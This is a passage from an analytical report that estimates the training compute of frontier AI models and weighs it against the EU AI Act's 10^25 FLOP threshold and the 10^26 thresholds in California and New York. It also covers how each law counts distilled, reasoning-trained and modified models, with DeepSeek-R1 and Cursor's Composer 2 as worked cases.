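Mistral's documentation gives neither a token count nor the length of the training run, but Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Lautier writes in *Mistral Large 4* that the company trained the model from scratch. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Mistral achieved the 35 per cent utilisation that Meta's figures imply for Llama, the cluster performed about 2.9 × 10^23 operations a day. It would have reached 10^25 after 35 days and 10^26 after roughly 350.

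| Assumed utilisation (16-bit peak) | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61 | 609 |
| 35 per cent | 35 | 348 |
| 50 per cent | 24 | 244 |

Training runs for models of this size commonly last about two months. DeepSeek trained V3 for nearly that long on about half as many chips of an older generation. Sixty days at 35 per cent of the chips' peak performance would give Large 4 about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have stayed below the 10^25 threshold only if the run was short or the chips were idle for much of it.

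Lautier also reports that Mistral followed the preview with three weeks of reinforcement learning. If all 3,800 chips had worked on it at the same rate, that stage would have added 6 × 10^24 operations. The real figure is probably much lower, because reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy. Mistral also does not say what share of the cluster it used.

Large 4 is probably above the EU's 10^25 line. The hardware is stronger evidence for this than the parameter count, and the later training can only raise the total. The evidence is still much weaker than for Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published every number the formula needs. Even at 50 per cent utilisation, Mistral would need most of a year of uninterrupted training to reach the American line, so the model is very probably outside the compute test in California and New York.

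Mistral could settle whether Large 4 falls in the AI Act's stricter tier, but news.at found nothing in the company's documents on how it classifies the model. The classification mainly affects whether the stricter tier's safety duties apply. The exemption for open-source models would probably not help Mistral in either tier. Its licence allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral, and the exemption doesn't allow such restrictions.

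## Outside estimates for models whose makers disclose little

Outsiders can calculate the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B from published parameter and token counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these counts for their models, so outsiders have to use other evidence, such as the size of a chip cluster, an executive's remark about cost, or test scores. Most published estimates come from Epoch AI. Some of its figures are off by a few per cent and others could be off by a factor of five or more, which matters because the EU and American compute thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

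### Estimates from chips and training time

Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, ranks counting operations from a model's architecture and data above the hardware method, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation, which is typically between 30 and 50 per cent in large training runs. The hardware method is still often the best one available for closed models.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is the standard example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, indicating that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, those chips could have performed 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak. Epoch AI's estimate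 is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

An estimate based on leaked figures is only as reliable as those figures. Below "Confident" (within a factor of 3), Epoch's guide has two looser grades, "Likely" (within a factor of 10) and "Speculative" (within a factor of 31), each a 90 per cent interval. It gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative" because both the chip count and the training duration come from secondhand reports. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4 anywhere from far below the EU threshold to far above the American one. That range seems too wide for a model with a reported chip count and duration, and Epoch uses the milder label "low-precision" for GPT-4 in its separate list of models above 10^25.

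The evidence for xAI's Grok-3 is better. Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and its owner Elon Musk, and labels the figure "high-precision". Grok-3 would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 only if this estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. In September 2026, the summary of findings on Epoch AI's website listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Both estimates are well above the EU and American thresholds.

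### Estimates from cost

Dividing a cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying those hours by the chip's realistic speed gives the compute. Epoch AI uses a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H100, usually $2. At $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Across the full price range and utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, 10^26 FLOP could cost from $83 million to $278 million.

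Even vague remarks about cost can therefore help estimate a model's training compute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". A cost of $20 million to $50 million implies roughly 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI used a similar comment from Anthropic to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. That range covers almost the whole gap between the two thresholds.

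The method is much less useful for models close to a threshold. For the first Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known training cost with the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company, and got 1.1 × 10^25. A 10 per cent discount on the price would raise that figure and lower utilisation would reduce it, so the estimate cannot show which side of the EU threshold the model is on. It is also seldom clear whether an executive's cost figure covers only the final training run, or what the company paid for its chips.

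### Estimates from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses nothing about hardware or cost, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, such as MMLU or GPQA (sets of exam-style questions), it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across all available benchmarks. Because newer models score higher for the same compute, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

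Epoch checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the data, estimated that model's compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the known figure. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth | Estimate on the right side of the EU line? |
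|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family together: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family together: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 | No |
| Llama 3 family together: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 | Yes |

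Both misclassified models were slightly below 10^25 but were estimated to be above it, and five of the seven estimates were too high. Seven results are few, but there is a reason to expect overestimates for recent models. A model trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curve reaches the same score with less compute, so the curve gives too high an estimate. Epoch declined to give a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

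Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 from its scores, and an error in that estimate could change the model's legal classification. If the estimate is too high by the average factor, the true figure is 1.7 × 10^25, still above the EU line. If it is too high by a factor of 5, the true figure is 7.6 × 10^24, below the EU line. If it is too low by a factor of 5, the true figure is 1.9 × 10^26, above the American line. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch gave GPT-4o a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, so it considers a figure below the EU line possible but unlikely.

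Allowing for a fivefold error, a benchmark estimate must exceed 5 × 10^25 to show that a model is above the EU line and be under 2 × 10^25 to show that it is below the American line. No estimate can do both, so benchmark scores alone cannot establish with that margin that a model is in the EU's stricter tier but outside the American laws. Allowing only for the average error, an estimate between 2.2 and 4.5 × 10^25 can establish this. The estimate for GPT-4o is in that range. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10^25, is not, because an average error could put the model below the EU line.

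The method has also become less useful. Epoch does not apply it to reasoning models, which spend extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Nearly every flagship model of 2026 is a reasoning model. Scores on many of the tests are also now close to the maximum. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. An S-shaped curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so two models with very different training compute would get nearly the same score there.

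### GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, two of Epoch AI's methods give estimates on different sides of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the spending analysis gives a middle estimate of about 2.7 × 10^26. The spending analysis assumes a training run of 90 to 165 days on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, with the cluster size based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Its estimates range from 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30 per cent utilisation, to 7.1 × 10^26, with the largest cluster, the longest run and 50 per cent utilisation.

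The hardware evidence deserves more weight here. Even the lowest hardware estimate is almost 50% higher than the benchmark figure and only just under 10^26, and it requires several unlikely values at once. GPT-4.5 was probably above the American threshold of 10^26, provided that OpenAI used the whole cluster for most of that time. Epoch's list still gives the benchmark figure, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26.

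Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, with a central figure of 1.5 × 10^26, and labels the estimate "speculative". It based the estimate on Opus 4 being larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25. The whole range for Opus 4 is at least five times the EU threshold of 10^25.

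GPT-5, from August 2025, shows why a better model can't be assumed to have used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI moved its effort from pre-training to reasoning training. Until 2024, developers commonly used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The new techniques let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI did this with a smaller model because experiments on a larger one would have taken time and chips it could not spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding.

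At the prices above, $22 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU line and well under the American one. Epoch did not present $22 million as the cost of GPT-5, which may have been much higher, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. The argument supports little more than a ranking of the two models by training compute. Since GPT-4.5 probably used between 1 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could be on either side of the American line. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but did not name the models.

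### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not disclosed how large Astra is, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but two executives have said roughly how many chips were used to train it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, putting the number at "~100K+" Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the training as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Both companies benefit from large numbers, but the conclusion does not depend on an exact count. At a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, 100,000 chips would have performed as follows.

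| Assumed utilisation | Days to reach 10^26 | FLOP after 90 days | FLOP after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 23 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 35 per cent | 13 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| 50 per cent | 9 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

To stay under the American threshold, OpenAI would have had to finish training Astra in about two weeks, or three if its chips ran inefficiently, but flagship runs take months. Even if the executives counted chips that joined for only part of the run, 15,000 chips running for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation would have been enough to cross that threshold. Astra is therefore almost certainly above both thresholds.

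How far above is less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but names no source for the duration. The cost is not independent evidence for the duration, because it is calculated from the same assumptions: 100,000 chips cost $540 million for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, and just over $1 billion for 120 days at $3.50. If the duration is right, Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4 and perhaps close to 10^27 FLOP. That fits a rule of thumb from Josh You of Epoch, whom Transformer quotes, that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 chips. He was probably thinking of H100s, and 100,000 Blackwell chips do the work of about 250,000 of those.

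Epoch's September 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 has thus probably come true. Weeks after Astra's release, a summary on Epoch's site still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it may be out of date. It describes a database of over 3,200 models, while Epoch's current pages list more than 3,700.

The table lists the closed models for which there is direct evidence. The ranges for Grok-3 and Grok 4 allow for an error of up to a factor of 3, and the range for GPT-4o is based on the average benchmark error.

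| Model | Main evidence | Central figure (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | EU line | American line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Stated cost | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 – 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | Probably below |
| GPT-4o | Benchmark scores | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 – 8.4 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 4 | Comparison with smaller Claude models | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 – 2 × 10^26 | Above | Uncertain |
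| GPT-4.5 | Chips and time | 2.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 – 7 × 10^26 | Above | Probably above |
| Grok-3 | Chips and time | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 – 1.4 × 10^27 | Above | Above |
| Grok 4 | Epoch's published figure | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 – 1.5 × 10^27 | Above | Above |
| GPT-6 Astra | Chips, with a reported duration | 7 – 9 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 – 1.3 × 10^27 | Above | Above |

### Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the closed Chinese models

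Epoch's list of large models predates Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence here on the two models' compute is indirect, based on what their developers could afford and what earlier models used.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A run of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million would be 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. This does not prove that Anthropic did such a run, and developers use most of their compute for other purposes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute, including $1.8 billion to serve users. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, or 6 per cent of the total, assuming middle values for its cluster, duration and price. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months on one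 run would be "pretty irresponsible".

The same 6 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly compute spending would be $600 million, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training for Opus 5.5 must have started earlier, when the budget was smaller. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so it would have been around $5 billion a quarter six months before, and 6 per cent of that would still pay for 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

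Opus 5.5's training compute can also be estimated indirectly from Opus 4's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One year of that growth would raise Opus 4's estimated range to between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27, entirely above the American line, and even a doubling would bring the low end up to the line. But a developer can improve a model while cutting its compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Opus 5.5 is almost certainly above the EU line and probably above the American one.

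The evidence for Gemini 4 Argon is thinner. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU chips that Google designs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom shipped the quarter before. Many of those chips will have arrived too late to train a flagship released that autumn, and Google need not use them for training. Epoch lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It includes Gemini 2.5 Pro without a figure because the model performs at least as well as its predecessors and Google has the chips. A 2026 Google flagship is very unlikely to be below 10^25 FLOP and is probably above 10^26, though the second estimate relies more on Google's resources than on anything known about Argon.

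The Chinese companies that keep their best models closed are even harder to place. The mid-2025 list has high-precision estimates for three Chinese models, the largest being 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Its highest Chinese estimate, 3.6 × 10^25 for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, is based on benchmark scores. No Chinese model on the list was estimated to have used even half the compute that the American threshold requires. A successor to Doubao-pro would have needed four times as much compute as Doubao-pro to reach that threshold, which is less than one year's growth at the frontier rate. ByteDance was one of seven companies that Epoch searched exhaustively because they had enough hardware for large-scale training.

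Alibaba was not among those seven, but neither was Anthropic, so Alibaba's absence means little. The most useful clue to the training compute of its closed Qwen flagships is the open model Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 27 per cent more would cross the EU line. A larger flagship released a year or more later has probably crossed it, unless Alibaba saved compute through a mixture-of-experts design, as DeepSeek did with V3. The stated evidence includes no comparable clue to whether ByteDance or Alibaba has crossed the American line.

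### How many models are above each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. Its page still showed these figures on 24 November 2026, when Epoch last updated its wider database, so the current numbers are at least this high.

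Nine of the 33 models have high-precision estimates, 14 have low-precision ones and 10 are classed as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, have no figure. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because of Epoch's judgement. Its developer said it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which had used that much. Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch added it.

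Epoch also counts training runs rather than releases, so variants of Llama 3.1 405B are one entry, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model in its forecasts. A regulator would get a higher number if it treated each modified version separately, and a lower one if it left out models never offered in its territory.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 project these counts forward. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume 40 per cent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of training compute. Epoch's forecast is based on investment in the largest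 training run, chip prices and speeds, training time, and the number of notable models a year.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
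| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

Epoch's forecast for the end of 2026 varies widely with its assumptions, from 10 models above 10^26 if investment stalls once the clusters already under construction are finished, to 80 if many companies can afford the largest runs. The two central forecasts, 24 and about 30, are close, but both use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, all the real values fell inside their intervals, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years, so the test is little evidence of its accuracy for later ones.

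The mid-2025 count fits the forecast for 10^25. Epoch listed 24 models above that threshold at the end of 2024 and 33 about half a year later. Another nine in the second half of 2025 would have made 42 by the end of the year, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45. Epoch usually adds models to its list some months after their release, so later additions would raise the total further.

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for 10^26 with any confidence. Epoch's mid-2025 list has two models with figures above that line, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4.5 would be a third based on the hardware evidence. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed it, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon probably have too. Those seven are well short of the 12 at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026, but developers have released many models not discussed here. In mid-November,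 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led its index of model capabilities. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra by training GPT-6 Astra further, Epoch's rule would count them as one model.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The largest run is now somewhere between Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 and 10^27, so this threshold would currently be between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, just under or at the American threshold. By 2028 it would be far above the American threshold, which is fixed and would cover a growing number of models.

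## How each law counts distilled, reasoning-trained and modified models

Few flagship models of 2026 come from a single training run. A developer usually trains a base model, puts it through reasoning training and uses the result to train smaller models through distillation. Other companies may then download one of these models and train it further. Each law therefore needs a rule for how much of the earlier training to count. For a small model distilled from a very large one, that rule can change the total training compute by a factor of more than a hundred.

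### What goes into the total

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two ways to count compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reasoning training and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that an AI model writes).

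The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the public cannot access that data. The provider must then include the compute for examples it discarded, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text.

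A provider that starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges those of several models, counts all the compute that produced them. But the annex lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that a provider need not include. The parent, or teacher, is the model whose outputs the new model, the student, learns from. The provider may also leave out reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

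The law firm DLA Piper told clients the opposite, saying that the compute count for distillations and quantised versions of a model must include the FLOP used to create the original. The firm is right about quantised versions, which keep the original's parameters at lower numerical precision, but the annex contradicts it on distillation. DLA Piper was writing about the text that the Commission published on 18 July 2025, so an outdated draft does not explain the difference.

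The exclusion applies even when the parent is a version of the same model. This matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations before DeepSeek trained it to imitate its own specialist versions. DeepSeek can leave the specialists' extra training out of the total, but the compute used to generate their text for the final model counts unless DeepSeek published that text. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter (two to write it and six to learn from it), so the imitation stage alone would need about 760 billion tokens to take V4 Pro past the threshold. Any reinforcement learning that DeepSeek applied directly to the final model also counts.

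California's and New York's much shorter rules count the original training run and the developer's own later training. Neither Counsel Stack's copy of the Californian code nor the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions synthetic data, merged models or the teacher model used in distillation, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether generating training data is part of training.

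| Compute | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training of inherited parameters | Counts | Counts towards the model's total, but see below on developers |
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned |
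| Training of a distillation's teacher | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Reward models, evaluations, failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |

The two states also define the frontier model and the frontier developer separately. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The result is a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and this company has used a thousandth of that. A regulator could argue that the company's total includes the original run, but "has used" more naturally refers to the company's own training. On that reading, a company that modifies someone else's frontier model has no duties in either state unless its own training exceeds the threshold.

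### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason. The Commission considers anything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run part of that model's lifecycle, so V3 and R1 count as one model and their compute is added together.

In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning stage took about 147,000 H800 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour gives the widely quoted cost of $294,000. When DeepSeek trained V3, each chip performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour. At the same rate, the reasoning stage would have taken 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 per cent of V3's compute, bringing R1's total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

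That rate may be too high or too low for reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating answers, but correcting it would not change the result. Even at their full 8-bit peak, the chips could have added only 1.1 × 10^24 operations. To take R1 past the EU's 10^25 threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use 6.7 × 10^24 operations on reasoning training, twice what it used to train V3. R1 is even further below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

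### Modifying another company's model

Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently.

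DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is equivalent to training V3 on about 5 trillion more tokens, or to 930,000 hours on DeepSeek's chips, which would cost about $1.9 million at $2 an hour. A company that exceeded this threshold would have to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, but would not have to repeat DeepSeek's work on the original model. It would enter the stricter tier only if the total compute, including what DeepSeek used to train V3, exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

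If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, fallback thresholds apply:

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | One third of it (1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for V3) |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

If DeepSeek had published nothing that allowed an estimate of V3's training compute, the threshold for modifying V3 would have been 33 times lower. The two fallback thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If a base model's tier is uncertain, as with Mistral Large 4, a modifier that could not estimate the base model's compute would not know which fallback to use.

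The relative rule produces odd results for very large models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is 1.3 × 10^25, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify Llama without meeting the criterion, even though that much compute would put a new model in the stricter tier. If the company did meet the criterion, its version would automatically count as a systemic-risk model because Llama is one, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

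Successive modifiers could also fall outside the rules. If five companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute of the version they received, starting from V3, the last version would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, though none of the five would have used a third of its starting model's compute.

R1 is a stronger case against the one-third figure than any of these. If another company had given V3 the same reasoning training that DeepSeek did, it would have turned an ordinary chatbot model into one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025 with 5 per cent of the original compute, far short of the criterion. DLA Piper says it has seen institutions rapidly change what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them on modest data sets, with nowhere near a third of the original compute.

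A lower percentage would not have helped much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improves a large language model by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the initial compute. The paper recommended that the United States count fine-tuning above 15 per cent towards the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. R1's reasoning training would be under 15 per cent too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that a developer can stop just below any threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning, and that a small amount is enough to remove a model's safeguards.

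The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could treat a modification that falls below it as a significant change. A company that modified V3 as DeepSeek did would be an obvious candidate.

### The R1 distillations

DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the R1 name. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples drawn mostly from R1's output. They are distillations of R1 and modifications of other companies' models, so the EU's rules on distillation and on modification both apply.

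Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them three times. Generating the examples with R1 took another 3 × 10^20. Meta had used roughly 6.3 × 10^24 to train a Llama of that size, so DeepSeek's contribution was less than a thousandth of the original compute and would have had to be about 400 times larger to reach a third. DeepSeek is therefore not a provider of the distilled Llama under the one-third criterion, even if the assumed token count is ten times too low.

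The model's own total is about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from Meta's training, which is below the EU threshold. DLA Piper's reading would add R1's 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The smaller versions are further below it under either reading, so the disagreement doesn't change the result for any of the six R1 distillations. All six are also far below 10^26.

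It is harder to say who is responsible for the distilled model. Meta is the provider of the original Llama but did not make the distilled version. DeepSeek made that version and put its own name on it, but did not modify Llama enough to meet the criterion. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes gaps of this kind to the Commission's decision not to define clearly what an AI model is, which leaves it unclear whether some modified models are regulated.

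### Composer 2, a modification above one third

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the base model in its launch post. A developer then found an identifier for Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in the responses of Cursor's interface, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the base model is Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued the pre-training on data that was largely code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

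According to Particle.news, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that he was referring to pre-training. Under either version, Cursor's share was about three quarters, or three times the base's, which is far above the criterion of one third of the original model's compute. Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into its additional training.

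The percentages convert to rough FLOP figures. The agency blog Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the model on which Moonshot built K2.5. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so its training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart shows equal shares of 7.5 per cent for K2 and K2.5, so the whole base took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

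| Model | Kimi base (FLOP) | Cursor's own training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10^24 (25 per cent) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10^24 (15 per cent) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

On these figures, the base model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and both Composer models are above it, because the rule on inherited parameters adds Moonshot's compute to Cursor's. Cursor reported the percentages itself and may have measured them in chip time, which would overstate its share because chips perform fewer operations per hour during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if Cursor's share were overstated more than fourfold.

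Cursor might escape the stricter tier in two other ways. It could argue that a specialised coding model is not general-purpose. That argument looks weak, since the Commission counts code as text and its examples of narrow models include ones for speech transcription and chess, while Composer 2 also plans, answers questions and searches the web. Cursor could also dispute that it was the modifier. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, and the Commission treats control of the parameters as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model. But Cursor chose the data and designed the training, and nothing suggests that it was acting on Moonshot's behalf.

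Neither Composer model is near the threshold in California and New York. Cursor says it is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 4 × 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold in both states without any inherited compute.

### Students of a frontier model

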